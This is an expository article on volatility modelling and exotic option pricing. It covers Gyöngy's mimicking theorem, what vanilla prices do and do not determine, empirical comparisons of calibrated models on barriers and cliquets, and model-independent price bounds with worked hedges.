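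### Gyöngy's theorem

The 1/3 in the tree is an average of 1 and 0, weighted by how likely each is when the share is at 100. A theorem that the mathematician István Gyöngy published in 1986 generalises this to continuous time. Take any model in which the price moves continuously, with a variance σ_T² that may be random and may depend on the whole past. Under mild conditions, a local volatility model with the following variance has the same marginal distribution on every date:

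σ_loc²(K, T) = E[σ_T² | S_T = K].

The right-hand side is the average variance at time T over all paths that are at K then. For example, if a share that is at 100 in a year is equally likely to have a volatility of 10% or 30%, the local variance there is (0.01 + 0.09)/2 = 0.05, and the local volatility is the square root of that, 22.4%.

The calendar spread in Dupire's formula shows why only the average matters. Its expected gain when the price is near K is proportional to the variance from then on, and today's price of the spread averages that gain over every route to K:

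∂C/∂T = ½ K² f(K, T) E[σ_T² | S_T = K].

Dividing both sides by ½K²f turns the left side into Dupire's formula and the right side into Gyöngy's average. Dupire later reached the result by a non-rigorous argument of this kind, according to *Mimicking an Itô process by a solution of a stochastic differential equation* (Brunick and Shreve, 2010). Gyöngy's proof was rigorous, but it required the variance to be bounded and to stay away from zero. Brunick and Shreve dropped both requirements and assumed only that the expected total variance is finite, so their result also covers popular stochastic volatility models such as Heston's, in which the variance moves at random but tends to drift back to a long-run level.

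Brunick and Shreve also give a discrete-time version of the argument. They construct a second process that starts at the same price as the first. On each date, its next move depends only on its current price, and has the distribution of the first process's next move from that price, averaged over all routes to it. If the two processes have the same price distribution on one date, they have the same distribution on the next, so their distributions match on every date. But the joint distribution of the current price and the highest price so far may differ between the two processes, and a one-touch depends on the highest price.

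They repair this by making the second process's moves depend on its running maximum as well as its current price. In the coin-toss market, a share that is at 100 on date 2 and has already been at 110 will certainly move again. The share is at 100 without having reached 110 with probability 5/8, of which 1/2 comes from never moving and 1/8 from falling to 90 and coming back. In that case, the probability that it moves next is (1/8)/(5/8) = 1/5, whereas the tree uses 1/3. Using 1/5 gives the one-touch its correct value, 1/4 + 5/8 × 1/10 = 15/48. The tree misprices it because a share at 100 that hasn't reached 110 is more likely than the average share at 100 to be one that never moves. But a bank couldn't find the 1/5 from vanilla prices, because they contain no information about the running maximum.

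The coin-toss market is an extreme case, but vanilla prices don't determine the joint distribution even in a market with no smile. In *Fake exponential Brownian motion*, Hobson (2012) constructs a process with continuous paths that gives every vanilla its Black-Scholes price but isn't the Black-Scholes model. It also begins with a coin toss. On heads, the share follows Black-Scholes with lower volatility. On tails, it follows a local volatility model chosen so that the two cases together give the original Black-Scholes distribution at each date.

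In a numerical example of Hobson's recipe, every implied volatility is 20% and a fair coin toss determines how the share's volatility behaves. After heads, the clock runs slower, so that volatility is about 18%. After tails, local volatility a year from now is about 22.2% at the starting price and falls towards 20% far away from it. If the share is back at its starting price after a year, the probability that the coin landed heads is about 5/9. Gyöngy's average of the squared volatilities is then 5/9 × 0.18² + 4/9 × 0.222², or 0.04, which is 20% squared. A bank that saw only vanilla prices would calculate a constant volatility of 20% and could not tell that the share's volatility depended on a coin toss.

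Gyöngy's theorem also gives a way to build any number of models that fit the same vanilla prices. A modeller takes any stochastic volatility model and multiplies its volatility by a function of price and date, called the leverage function, chosen so that the average variance at each price and date equals Dupire's local variance. In well-behaved cases the result, which practitioners call a stochastic-local volatility model, fits every vanilla, whichever stochastic volatility model it started from. Baker and colleagues mention this construction as an easy way to produce an infinite family of models that have the same volatility surface but behave differently afterwards.

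Weber and Wystup (2026), in *How to Start a Stochastic Volatility Process*, did this with euro-dollar quotes from 2021. They set up the random part of the volatility in five ways. One used constant parameters fitted only to the one-year smile, and on its own it fitted some other maturities badly. Adding the leverage function made all five versions fit the whole surface, but their one-touch prices still differed significantly.

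### Which payoffs vanilla prices determine

If a payoff g depends only on the price on one date, a bank can build it from vanillas with that maturity. Any smooth g satisfies

g(S) = g(S₀) + g′(S₀)(S − S₀) + ∫₀^S₀ g″(K) max(K − S, 0) dK + ∫_S₀^∞ g″(K) max(S − K, 0) dK.

The first two terms are cash and a holding of the asset. The integrals are portfolios of puts with strikes below today's price and calls with strikes above it, with g″(K) options at each strike. Models that agree on all vanilla prices must therefore agree on the price of g. The same is true of payoffs with a sudden step, because each is the limit of a call spread, in which you buy one call and sell another at a slightly higher strike. One example is a binary call, which pays a fixed sum if the asset price ends above the strike. Gatheral, in *The Volatility Surface*, plots its value under a stochastic and a local volatility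 model, and the two curves are almost indistinguishable. A one-touch pays the same sum if the asset price reaches the strike at any time before expiry, so models that agree on all vanilla prices can disagree on its value.

Surprisingly, vanilla prices also determine the value of one contract that depends on every day's price. A variance swap pays the sum of the squared daily returns until maturity, in exchange for a fixed amount agreed at the start. For a small daily return x, ln(1 + x) is approximately x − x²/2, so

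x² ≈ 2x − 2 ln(1 + x).

Adding this up over all the days gives

sum of squared returns ≈ 2 × (sum of returns) − 2 ln(S_T/S₀).

The first term on the right is the profit from always holding 2 euros' worth of the share, bought with borrowed money and adjusted every day. With zero interest, this profit has an expected value of zero under the risk-neutral probabilities. The second term is a log contract, a payoff that depends only on the final price. The fair fixed amount is therefore −2E[ln(S_T/S₀)]. By the formula for g, this is the price of a portfolio of vanillas with 2/K² options at each strike. Every model that fits the vanillas and has continuous price paths gives the variance swap the same price, whether its volatility is constant, local or stochastic.

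This is why the expected number of moves is 1.5 in both markets in the earlier example. The contract in that example counts squared price changes instead of squared returns, so the matching one-date payoff is S² rather than the logarithm. The expected sum of squared changes equals the variance of the price on date 3, which is 150 in both markets. Each move contributes 100, so the expected number of moves is 150/100 = 1.5.

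The argument for returns fails when the share price jumps, because the approximation for ln(1 + x) is accurate only when x is small. If the price falls by 1% in a day, the squared return is 0.0001 and the hedge earns 0.0001007. If it falls by 20%, the squared return is 0.0400 and the hedge earns 0.0463. A model with jumps can therefore price a variance swap differently from a continuous model, even when both fit the same vanillas.

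Even without jumps, vanilla prices don't determine the prices of options on variance. The call on the number of moves was one example. Another is an option on forward variance, the price the market will set at a future date for variance over the period that follows. In Dupire's Nikkei example, if there were no smile, variance swaps would imply a volatility of about 15.7% for the second half-year. Bergomi (2005), in *Smile dynamics II*, notes that variance swap prices depend only on implied volatilities at the time, because vanillas can replicate the contract. But consider an option that pays if the implied volatility for the second half-year has risen above 15.7% by the end of the first. Its price depends on how much that implied volatility is likely to move, so a bank needs a model of how implied volatilities change to price it.

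GlobalCapital's *The Information Smile Gives Away* explains that a smile determines the total variance that accumulates by each maturity, but not how much of it comes from jumps, from random movements in volatility, or from volatility's dependence on the asset price. Changing this mix can change the joint distribution, and with it the prices of barrier and forward-start options. Bergomi's *Stochastic Volatility Modeling* (2015) likewise says that vanilla smiles only loosely constrain forward-start options.

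Ayache and colleagues say that local volatility isn't a model at all, and compare it with the epicycles that astronomers once added to planetary orbits to match observations. In their view, it is merely the average variance of some more realistic process, and vanillas may be the worst options to calibrate to if one wants to identify that process. Gyöngy's theorem supports the claim about average variance, but the claim about vanillas goes too far, because a model that misprices them has the wrong marginal distributions, which can't help with exotics. According to Brunick and Shreve, Dupire himself claimed only that "the market prices European options as if the process was this diffusion".

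### Future smiles

Traders often describe the same gap in terms of the future prices of vanillas. Suppose the share in the earlier example is at 100 on date 2. In the tree, a call with strike 100 that matures on date 3 then costs 1.67, whatever the share did before. In the coin-toss market, it costs 5 if the share has ever moved and nothing if it hasn't. Given a price of 100, the probability that the share has moved is 1/3, so the call's average price is 5 × 1/3 = 1.67, and today's vanilla prices are the same in both models. An option to buy that call on date 2 for 2, known as a compound option, is worth 2.25 in the tree and 3.00 in the coin-toss market. It is worth more in the coin-toss market because the holder can buy the call when it costs 5 and decline when it costs nothing.

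With many strikes, the future prices of the calls give a whole future smile. Once the bank has fitted a local volatility model's surface, the asset price and the date determine every later implied volatility. *Managing Smile Risk* (Hagan, Kumar and colleagues, 2002) showed that these future smiles behave oddly. It found that when local volatility depends only on the asset price, an option's implied volatility is close to the local volatility halfway between the current price and the strike.

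Suppose the asset price is 100 and the smile is a parabola with its lowest point at a strike of 100. To fit it, the model needs a local volatility surface that is also lowest at 100, and this surface stays fixed when the price moves. If the price rises to 110, the halfway rule would put the smile's new lowest point at a strike of 90. A correction for curvature that Hagan and colleagues include changes this to 95, and the whole curve also shifts upwards. The smile therefore moves to lower strikes when the asset price rises. Hagan and colleagues write that in real markets the two typically move in the same direction, and that hedges based on the model can do worse than plain Black-Scholes hedges.

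Their alternative is the SABR model, in which the forward price F and its volatility α both move at random:

dF = αF^β dW₁, dα = να dW₂.

Here β sets how volatility depends on the price level, ν is the volatility of the volatility, and ρ is the correlation between the two random shocks. SABR can closely fit the same smile for a given maturity, but its smile moves with the price. Two models can therefore match the same quotes now but predict different quotes after the price moves.

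Later work suggests that the contrast is smaller than it looks when the smile slopes, as it does for share indices. In SABR, if ρ is negative, volatility tends to rise when the price falls. *Skew and implied leverage effect* (Vargas, Dao and Bouchaud, 2013) studies the ratio of this response, measured at a strike equal to the current price, to the slope of the smile. For a class of linear models, the ratio falls from 2 at short maturities to 1 at long ones. The halfway rule also gives 2 for local volatility, so at short maturities the two kinds of model can agree on the average response. *Bartlett's delta in the SABR model* (2017) finds that a hedge that allows for this average response barely depends on the details of the model. The models still differ in how much volatility scatters around that average. A local volatility model has no scatter, because the price determines the volatility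 completely.

That scatter affects the shape of future smiles, as Baker and colleagues show for currencies. They fitted a local and a stochastic volatility model to the same three six-month quotes and compared the three-month smiles each predicted for different future exchange rates. In the local volatility model, the smile moved in the opposite direction to the exchange rate and lost curvature after large moves. In the stochastic volatility model, it kept roughly its original slope and became more curved than today's smile. The extra curvature comes from not knowing what volatility will be when those three months begin.

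They then tested whether this difference accounts for the prices of barrier options, using a down-and-out call, which is cancelled if the exchange rate falls to a barrier. To hedge it, a bank buys the matching vanilla call and takes positions in puts with strikes below the barrier. It chooses the amounts so that the package would be worth zero if the rate reached the barrier on any of eight dates. If the barrier is never reached, the puts expire worthless and the vanilla call pays the same as the down-and-out call. If it is reached, the bank sells the package for nothing. The right amounts depend on the prices of the call and puts when the rate reaches the barrier, and therefore on the future smile.

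Baker and colleagues ran this calculation with today's vanilla prices, taking only the smiles at the barrier from each model. The results came close to each model's own barrier prices, and for local volatility the curves were practically indistinguishable. So most of the difference between the two models' prices for this kind of option comes from their different vanilla prices at the moment the barrier is hit. The method is only approximate for stochastic volatility, because it uses an average smile for each date and ignores whether the rate has already crossed the barrier.

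Other exotics depend even more directly on future volatility. A Napoleon pays a yearly coupon equal to a fixed rate plus the worst monthly return of the year, but never less than zero. Gatheral's example is a note from the Italian bank Mediobanca that ran from 2002 to 2005. Its fixed rate was 10%, and the worst monthly return was averaged over three stock indices. Higher volatility makes the worst month worse, which lowers the coupon until it reaches zero.

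In a simplified version with one index, a fixed rate of 10% and twelve independent monthly returns that are normal with mean zero, the expected coupon is about 5.3% if volatility in the coupon year is 10%, and about 0.5% if it is 30%. A model in which these two volatilities are equally likely gives an expected coupon of 2.9%. A model in which volatility is certain to be 22.4% has the same expected variance, so a variance swap would have the same price in both models, but the expected coupon is only 1.2%. More than half of the expected coupon in the first model therefore comes from uncertainty about future volatility.

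Local volatility models also tend to predict that smiles will fade. Ayache and colleagues show a surface fitted to S&P 500 options from October 1995 in which local volatility is roughly constant at distant dates, so the model implies that options sold years later will have almost no smile. They call this inconsistent with the market, where the smile had persisted for the previous 15 years. A bank using such a surface to price a Napoleon with coupons several years away would be assuming that the smile will nearly vanish by then.

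## How large are the disagreements between calibrated models?

In the three-step example, a bank that matched every vanilla price still overpriced a one-touch by 13%. Researchers have made similar comparisons with models that banks use, fitted to real option prices. The models' exotic prices differ by anywhere from a fraction of a percent to a factor of two or more, depending on the exotic. A close fit to vanillas is a poor guide to accuracy on exotics.

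### Two models with the same vanilla prices

Two models fitted to the same quotes rarely match them equally well, so part of any disagreement over exotics may come from differences in how they price vanillas. *The Effect of Model Risk on the Valuation of Barrier Options*, by Hirsa, Courtadon and Madan, avoids this problem. The paper first fits a model called VGSA to S&P 500 option prices from 13 December 2000. In VGSA, the index moves only by jumps, most of them tiny, and the pace of the jumps varies at random. The paper then applies Dupire's formula to the fitted model's call prices instead of the market quotes. The resulting local volatility model gives every vanilla the same price as VGSA does, apart from numerical error.

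They used both models to price up-and-out calls, which are calls that cease to exist if the index rises to a barrier. These are some of the results, in index points:

| Strike | Barrier | Local volatility, 3 months | VGSA, 3 months | Local volatility, 9 months | VGSA, 9 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1300 | 1600 | 65.13 | 71.82 | 26.92 | 42.63 |
| 1200 | 1500 | 56.32 | 79.00 | 14.81 | 31.59 |
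| 1200 | 1450 | 26.00 | 44.17 | 5.49 | 15.24 |
| 1400 | 1450 | 0.31 | 1.01 | 0.06 | 0.37 |

The gap between the local volatility and VGSA prices widens as the barrier gets closer and the maturity gets longer, because the index has more chances to reach the barrier and the models differ in how often it does. The local volatility price is 9% below the VGSA price for the highest barrier and the shortest maturity. For a barrier of 1450 and a maturity of nine months, the VGSA price is almost three times the local volatility price at a strike of 1200 and six times at a strike of 1400.

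Percentages can exaggerate the disagreement, though. The last contract in the table is worth less than half a point in either model. A knock-in and a knock-out add up to a vanilla, so the two models must also disagree by 9.75 points, in the opposite direction, about the nine-month up-and-in call with strike 1200 and barrier 1450. That call is worth far more than the up-and-out call, so 9.75 points is a much smaller percentage of its price.

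Part of the gap may also come from how the prices were computed. Hirsa and colleagues priced the local volatility model by solving an equation that applies the barrier continuously, but they priced VGSA by simulation. A simulation that checks the barrier only at intervals misses some crossings and so overvalues a knock-out option. The prices of these options are very sensitive to the barrier level. In the local volatility model, moving it from 1450 to 1500 raises the nine-month price for a strike of 1200 from 5.49 to 14.81. Still, the difference in method is unlikely to explain most of a threefold gap.

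The same paper also compares two simpler models, using prices from 19 October 2000, when the index was at about 1389. One is variance gamma, which is VGSA without the changes of pace. The other is the constant elasticity of variance (CEV) model, a local volatility model in which volatility is proportional to a power of the index level. Both were fitted separately to each maturity. A call with strike 1300, barrier 1600 and just under five months to run was worth 80.10 in variance gamma and 52.12 in CEV. The jump model gives the higher price in all 138 pairs of prices across the two comparisons.

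Hirsa and colleagues argue that the right price depends on how well the bank can hedge with the money it receives for the option, and they don't say which price is right.

In *A Perfect Calibration! Now What?* (2004), Schoutens, Simons and Tistaert fitted a wider range of models to a single implied volatility surface. Some had stochastic volatility, and in others the price moved by jumps. Detlefsen and Härdle, in *Calibration Risk for Exotic Options in the Heston model*, summarise the largest price differences in that study as 15% for lookbacks, 40% for cliquets and 200% for barrier options. These are maxima over many models and contracts, so a typical pair of models would differ by less. A lookback call pays the difference between the final price and the lowest price during the option's life. A cliquet pays the sum of the returns over several periods, after limiting each one. If the limits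 are −8% and +8%, returns of 12%, 5% and −3% count as 8%, 5% and −3%, so the cliquet pays 10%.

### One model fitted in different ways

Disagreements come from how the fit is measured as well as from the choice of model. Heston's model has five parameters, far too few to match a whole surface exactly, so whoever calibrates it has to decide what counts as a close fit. An error of 0.10 is small for an option worth 50 but is half the value of one worth 0.20. Minimising errors in price therefore gives most weight to expensive options, while minimising percentage errors gives most weight to cheap ones.

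Detlefsen and Härdle measured how the choice of error measure affects exotic option prices, using 51 weekly surfaces of DAX options from 2003 and 2004. They fitted Heston's model in four ways, by minimising absolute or relative errors in either prices or implied volatilities. They also fitted the Bates model, which adds occasional jumps to Heston's. They reported that the choice of error measure changed prices by at most 13% for barrier options and 6% for cliquets. The 6% looks low for the Bates model, because its prices for one-year cliquets are typically about 10% lower under one measure than under another.

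When they calibrated both models by minimising absolute errors in implied volatility, the average error was 0.68 percentage points for Heston and 0.60 for Bates. That 0.08-point difference would hardly matter for pricing vanilla options. Yet the Bates prices were typically 12–13% lower than the Heston prices for down-and-out puts and 11–14% higher for cliquets.

Guillaume and Schoutens (2011), in *Calibration risk*, found much wider spreads within Heston's model alone. They used S&P 500 options from 2006 to 2009 and varied two things. One was the error measure, for which they had three choices. The other was how to set the initial and long-run variance. They either fitted both to the option prices like the other parameters or took them from the VIX, an index of expected volatility derived from S&P 500 options. For the long-run variance, they could use averages of past VIX values or the prices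 of options on the VIX itself. This made six procedures and 18 calibrations in all. They measured disagreement as the gap between the highest and lowest of the 18 prices, divided by their average. For two-year contracts the results were:

| Contract | 31 Oct 2006 | 18 Sept 2008 | 11 Dec 2008 | 19 Oct 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookback call | 19% | 26% | 34% | 17% |
| Down-and-in put, barrier 25% below the index | 63% | 18% | 42% | 19% |
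| Up-and-in call, barrier 25% above the index | 82% | 35% | 39% | 24% |
| Cliquet | 15% | 23% | 27% | 18% |

The spread was 912% for a three-month up-and-in call in October 2006. Markets were calm then, and a 25% rise within three months was so unlikely that the option was nearly worthless in most of the calibrations.

Not all 18 calibrations fitted the vanillas well, so the differences in the table are larger than those between equally good fits. The four procedures that used averages of past VIX values generally fitted worse than the other two, and the three- and five-year averages took more than a year to reflect the financial crisis. A fairer comparison is between the two best procedures, the full fit and the one that used VIX options, which fitted the vanillas about equally well except in late 2008. On the three dates for which Guillaume and Schoutens list lookback prices, the prices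 from these two procedures differed by 0.3% to 5%. Guillaume and Schoutens report larger differences for cliquets and barrier options.

### Tests in which the true price is known

None of these comparisons can show which model is closer to the truth, because they only measure disagreement. Hull and Suo got around this by treating a fitted model as the real market. They fitted a stochastic volatility model to S&P 500 options and, separately, to options on the dollar against the Swiss franc, and calculated vanilla prices from each fitted model. Like a trader who sees only those prices, they then fitted a local volatility model to them exactly and used it to price exotics. As a benchmark, they also priced each exotic with Black-Scholes, using a single implied volatility.

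The contracts below last two years, and values are percentages of the initial asset price, which is 100. All the knock-out calls have a strike of 100. The compound option gives the right to buy a call after one year for 10.8.

| Contract | True value, index | Local volatility error | Black-Scholes error | True value, currency | Local volatility error | Black-Scholes error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
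| Compound option | 10.42 | −0.4% | +4.1% | 2.83 | −1.7% | −4.8% |
| Knock-out call, barrier 90 | 10.55 | −0.5% | +0.5% | 7.72 | +0.5% | +0.4% |
| Knock-out call, barrier 120 | 0.34 | −24.2% | −33.3% | 1.44 | −10.6% | −4.2% |
| Knock-out call, barrier 130 | 1.39 | −18.1% | −38.6% | 3.41 | −4.4% | +6.6% |
| Knock-out call, barrier 150 | 6.20 | −10.2% | −43.9% | 6.62 | −0.9% | +10.4% |

Local volatility priced compound options well, with errors below 2% whenever the option was worth more than 1% of the asset price. It did much worse on up-and-out calls, and in tests with other maturities Hull and Suo found that the largest percentage errors grew with the life of the option. An exact fit to the smile didn't always help. For the currency call with a barrier at 120, local volatility had more than twice the error of Black-Scholes, which ignores the smile.

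Hull and Suo attribute the errors to how an option's value responds to volatility. Take a two-year up-and-out call with a strike of 100 and a barrier of 130, on a share that costs 100, with a zero interest rate. Its Black-Scholes price is 3.97 if volatility is 10% and 0.63 if it is 30%. If the two are equally likely and volatility doesn't depend on the direction of the share price, the option is worth the average, 2.30. A model with a constant volatility of 22.4% has the same expected variance but gives a price of only 1.29. The holder gains more from a quiet market than they lose from a turbulent one, so uncertainty about volatility makes the option more valuable. Local volatility models include some of this uncertainty, because volatility depends on where the share price goes, but less than stochastic volatility models do. A compound option's value is nearly linear in volatility, so the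 uncertainty hardly affects it.

They also define an option's degree of path dependence as the number of times someone must observe the asset price to work out the payoff, and conjecture that the local volatility model gets worse as that number rises. The reasoning is that each additional date makes the payoff depend on more of the joint distribution of prices across dates, which vanilla option prices do not determine. The main results agree with the conjecture, since a compound option involves two dates and a barrier option involves all of them.

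The curvature of an option's price in volatility is a better guide to how much models disagree than the number of dates the option depends on. In their table, a call with a barrier at 90 had an error of only about 0.5% in both markets, although it depends on as many dates as a call with a barrier at 130. Variance swaps also depend on every day's price, yet all continuous models that fit the vanillas agree on them. An up-and-out call, such as the one with a barrier at 130, disappears just when it has become valuable, so its price curves sharply as volatility changes. A call with a barrier at 90 has already lost most of its value when it disappears.

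A nearly correct price doesn't guarantee a correct hedge. For an index call with a strike of 90 and a barrier at 80, the local volatility model's price was only 0.4% too low. If initial volatility rises by one percentage point, the option's true value falls by 0.034% of the asset price, but in the model it rises by 0.035%. The amounts are small, but a bank that relied on the model would hedge against volatility changes in the wrong direction.

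Diaz-Lozano and Kloster (2026), in *A Wiener Chaos Approach to Martingale Modelling and Implied Volatility Calibration*, ran a similar test with a better outcome. In their model, the final asset price is a weighted sum of polynomials in random shocks, and the price on any earlier date is the expected final price, so the martingale condition holds automatically. The weights have no economic meaning and are chosen only to reproduce the option prices. Diaz-Lozano and Kloster took Heston's model as the truth and calculated 63 call prices from it, at seven maturities and nine strikes. They then fitted two versions of their own model to these prices, one with 119 weights and one with 324. The average error in implied volatility was below 0.1 percentage points in both versions. At six maturities left out of the fit, it was about 0.2 points in one version and 0.4 in the other.

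The model valued the exotics close to their true values, even though it had more weights than prices to fit and so might have matched the vanillas well and priced other options badly. It matched down-and-out calls well at every strike. For forward-start calls, the implied volatilities were slightly too curved when the strike was set later. For lookbacks, the version with 324 weights gave values that were too high at maturities of around ten months.

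This shows that a flexible model fitted only to vanillas can price exotics correctly, but the test was fairly easy. Both models are continuous and have two sources of randomness. The fitting procedure also starts with weights near zero and penalises large ones, so it probably finds a simple process among the many that match the calls, and Heston's model is fairly simple too. Down-and-out calls are the kind of barrier option on which even local volatility did well in Hull and Suo's test, and up-and-out calls would have been harder. The forward-start calls lasted a year and had their strikes set within the first four months, which makes them fairly similar to vanillas.

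Diaz-Lozano and Kloster also prove that if their model's price paths are close to the true ones on average, its prices for many exotics are close too. But calibration only brings the vanilla prices close, not the paths. The theorem also excludes barrier options, because their payoffs change abruptly when the path touches the barrier.

### Comparisons with a bank's valuations and market prices

An invented market may differ from the real one. Jessen and Poulsen (2013), in *Empirical Performance of Models for Barrier Option Valuation*, used a rare set of real valuations from Danske Bank, Denmark's largest bank. The bank's risk managers asked its currency traders to value all the barrier options on their books every day. The data contain 3,108 daily valuations of 156 contracts on the euro-dollar exchange rate, from January 2004 to September 2005. For each day, Jessen and Poulsen fitted five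 models to 12 vanilla option prices from a separate source and compared the models' barrier prices with the traders' values.

The comparison includes Heston, CEV, variance gamma, Black-Scholes and Merton's jump-diffusion model, which adds occasional large jumps to Black-Scholes. The first two columns below give the average absolute error, and the third gives the average signed error.

| Model | Vanilla error | Barrier error | Average barrier error with sign |
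|---|---|---|---|
| Heston | 2.2% | 7.8% | −3.5% |
| Merton | 2.3% | 29.3% | −22.5% |
| CEV | 4.5% | 8.5% | +0.1% |
| Variance gamma | 4.8% | 79.5% | +66.7% |
| Black-Scholes | 4.9% | 8.3% | +2.7% |

Heston and Merton fit vanillas about equally well, but Merton's errors on barriers were almost four times Heston's. Black-Scholes had the worst fit to vanillas of the five models and the second-smallest barrier errors. The rank correlation between vanilla and barrier errors, which would be 1 if the models came in the same order on both, is 0.3, and with only five models that could easily be chance. Knowing whether a model contains jumps would have been much more useful for predicting its barrier errors, since the three models without jumps had errors of about 8% and the two with jumps did far worse. Bates, which has jumps, fit vanillas as well as Heston and Merton did, but its average barrier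 error was 24.7%.

The errors also depended on the type of barrier option. Some, such as up-and-out calls, are in the money when the price reaches the barrier, so a tiny price movement can create or destroy a lot of value. The average error for these options was 11.1% with Black-Scholes and 10.4% with Heston, compared with about 4% for the others in both models.

All these errors are measured against the traders' own valuations of the options. Nobody had to buy or sell at those values, and the traders presumably used a model to produce them. If that model resembled Black-Scholes, Black-Scholes would score well even if it was wrong about the euro. Jessen and Poulsen raise this possibility but reply that, if it were the only explanation, the Black-Scholes results should get worse quickly with parameters several days old. With parameters five days old, the average barrier error was 10.6% for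 Black-Scholes and 10.1% for Heston, so neither had an obvious advantage. This does not seem to settle the matter, because traders who used a formula like Black-Scholes every day would produce much the same pattern.

However, the disagreement between the models doesn't depend on the traders' methods. Merton's prices were 22.5% below the traders' values on average, while variance gamma's were 66.7% above them. The two jump models therefore differed by roughly a factor of two, so at least one must be badly wrong whatever the options were really worth. Models with similar scores can also disagree. Heston and Black-Scholes each missed the traders' values by about 8%, but their prices differed from each other by 8.4% on average.

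Market prices for barrier options exist in a few places. Junike, Schoutens and Stier (2021), in *Performance of advanced stock price models when it becomes exotic*, fitted several models to vanilla options on the DAX and compared their prices for down-and-out calls with market prices. The Bates model, which adds jumps to Heston's model, reproduced the barrier prices very well, whereas Heston's model and a local volatility model gave prices about 5–6% too low. Some other models with jumps also gave prices that were too low, and one gave prices that were too high. In the Danish data, by contrast, adding jumps to Heston's model had made it much worse.

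The two studies differ in the asset, the type of barrier and the source of the prices, so they don't contradict each other. But a bank couldn't use either one to choose a model for the other market. Market prices are also an imperfect standard. Junike and colleagues suggest that many models give prices below the market's because sellers of barrier options charge a higher margin or want compensation for extra risks, including the risk that their own model is wrong. If so, even a perfect model of the DAX would give prices below the market's, and a model that matched market prices exactly would overvalue the options.

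## What do vanilla prices guarantee about an exotic price without any model?

Comparisons between fitted models cover only the models that somebody chose to fit. In robust pricing, a bank instead considers every model in which the asset price is a martingale and every vanilla has its quoted price. The problem, as set out in *Model-independent upper bounds for the prices of Bermudan options with convex payoffs* (2025), is to find the exotic's highest and lowest expected payoffs across all these models. Vanilla prices alone can't rule out any price between those two.

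### A market with two dates

Suppose a share costs 100 and interest is zero. Vanilla prices show that the share will be at 90 or 110 on date 1, with equal probability, and at 80, 100 or 120 on date 2, with probabilities 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. A bank wants to price a call with strike 100 that matures on date 2 but becomes void if the share is at 110 on date 1. This knock-out call pays 20 if the share goes from 90 to 120, and nothing otherwise. The same call without the knock-out condition pays 20 whenever the share ends at 120, so it costs 0.3 × 20 = 6.

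A model has to give a probability to each of six paths. Let x be the probability of going from 90 to 120. The other five probabilities then follow:

| Price on date 1 | 80 on date 2 | 100 on date 2 | 120 on date 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 0.25 + x | 0.25 − 2x | x | 0.5 |
| 110 | 0.05 − x | 0.15 + 2x | 0.30 − x | 0.5 |
| Total | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 1 |

The rows and columns must add up to the marginal distributions, and the martingale condition requires the average price on date 2 to be 90 in the first row and 110 in the second. That makes five independent equations for six unknowns, so one number, x, stays free. No probability can be negative, which limits x to between 0 and 0.05. The price of the knock-out call is 20x, so it can be anything from 0 to 1.

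The martingale condition accounts for most of the narrowing. With the marginal distributions alone, x could be as high as 0.3, because every path that ends at 120 could pass through 90. The knock-out call would then be worth 6, as much as the plain call.

The upper limit of 1 is also the cost of a hedge. The bank buys the plain date-2 call for 6 and sells a date-1 call with strike 100 for 5. If the share is at 110 on date 1, the bank also shorts one share, which means that it sells a borrowed share and buys it back on date 2. If the share is at 90, it does nothing more. The hedge pays at least as much as the knock-out call on every path:

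| Path | Date-1 call sold | Date-2 call bought | Short share | Hedge in total | Knock-out call |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90, 80 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 90, 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 90, 120 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 110, 80 | −10 | 0 | 30 | 20 | 0 |
| 110, 100 | −10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 110, 120 | −10 | 20 | −10 | 0 | 0 |

If a client pays 1.20 for the knock-out call, the bank can spend 1 on the hedge and keep 0.20 whatever the share does. It also gains 20 if the share falls from 110 to 80. No cheaper hedge can cover the knock-out call on every path, because the call is worth 1 in the model with x = 0.05, and anything that always pays at least as much must cost at least 1. The share never falls from 110 to 80 in that model, so the hedge pays exactly what the knock-out call pays.

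Because the lower limit is 0, a buyer who pays the bank 0.80 for the knock-out call can't lock in a profit. In the model with x = 0, the call never pays. The matching knock-in call must be worth between 5 and 6.

### The highest price and the cheapest hedge

This kind of hedge is called semi-static, because the bank buys its vanillas once and afterwards trades only the asset. For an exotic that depends on the prices S₁, …, Sₙ on n dates, its payoff is

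u₁(S₁) + … + uₙ(Sₙ) + Δ₁(S₁)(S₂ − S₁) + … + Δₙ₋₁(S₁, …, Sₙ₋₁)(Sₙ − Sₙ₋₁).

Each u is a portfolio of vanillas that mature on one date, and each Δ is the number of shares the bank holds until the next date. That number may depend on all the prices so far. In the example, u₁ is minus the date-1 call, u₂ is the date-2 call, and Δ₁ is −1 if the share price is 110 and 0 if it is 90.

A hedge that always covers the exotic must cost at least as much as the exotic's price in any of these martingale models, because in each model the share trades have an expected gain of zero and the vanillas are worth their market prices. The cheapest such hedge therefore can't cost less than the highest model price. Whether it can cost more is harder to determine. If it did, there would be prices that none of these models produces but that nobody could exploit with such a hedge.

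Beiglböck, Henry-Labordère and Penkner (2011), in *Model-Independent Bounds for Option Prices*, proved that the two values are equal. Their theorem assumes zero interest and a call price for every strike on each of the n dates. It also has these conditions:

- At least one martingale model matches the vanillas. This is true if the marginal distributions all have the same mean and no call is worth less than one with the same strike and an earlier maturity.
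- The payoff is at most K(1 + |S₁| + … + |Sₙ|) for some constant K. A contract that pays the square of the share price would break this condition.
- If the payoff jumps at some price, its value there is at least as high as its values just beside it. Mathematicians call such a function upper semi-continuous.

For the lowest price, the last two conditions apply to the negative of the payoff, and the hedge is the most expensive portfolio that never pays more than the exotic.

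If the share can take only finitely many prices, the theorem is ordinary linear programming duality. For the general case, Beiglböck and colleagues start from optimal transport, the problem of moving a pile of sand into a new shape with the least work. Its duality theorem covers joint distributions with given marginals but doesn't include the martingale condition. To impose that condition, they add the profit from share trades as a penalty. If a joint distribution isn't a martingale, some trading rule makes a profit on average under it, and trading on a larger scale makes the penalty as large as you like, so only martingales remain.

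Some model always attains the highest price, but there may be no cheapest hedge. In one counterexample, the date-2 price is uniform between 0 and 2, and the date-1 price takes infinitely many values. Only one martingale model fits the vanilla prices, so they determine every exotic price. Yet for a contract that pays the size of the move between the two dates, no hedge costs exactly the determined price. A bank can hedge the contract for an amount as close to that price as it likes, using only finitely many calls.

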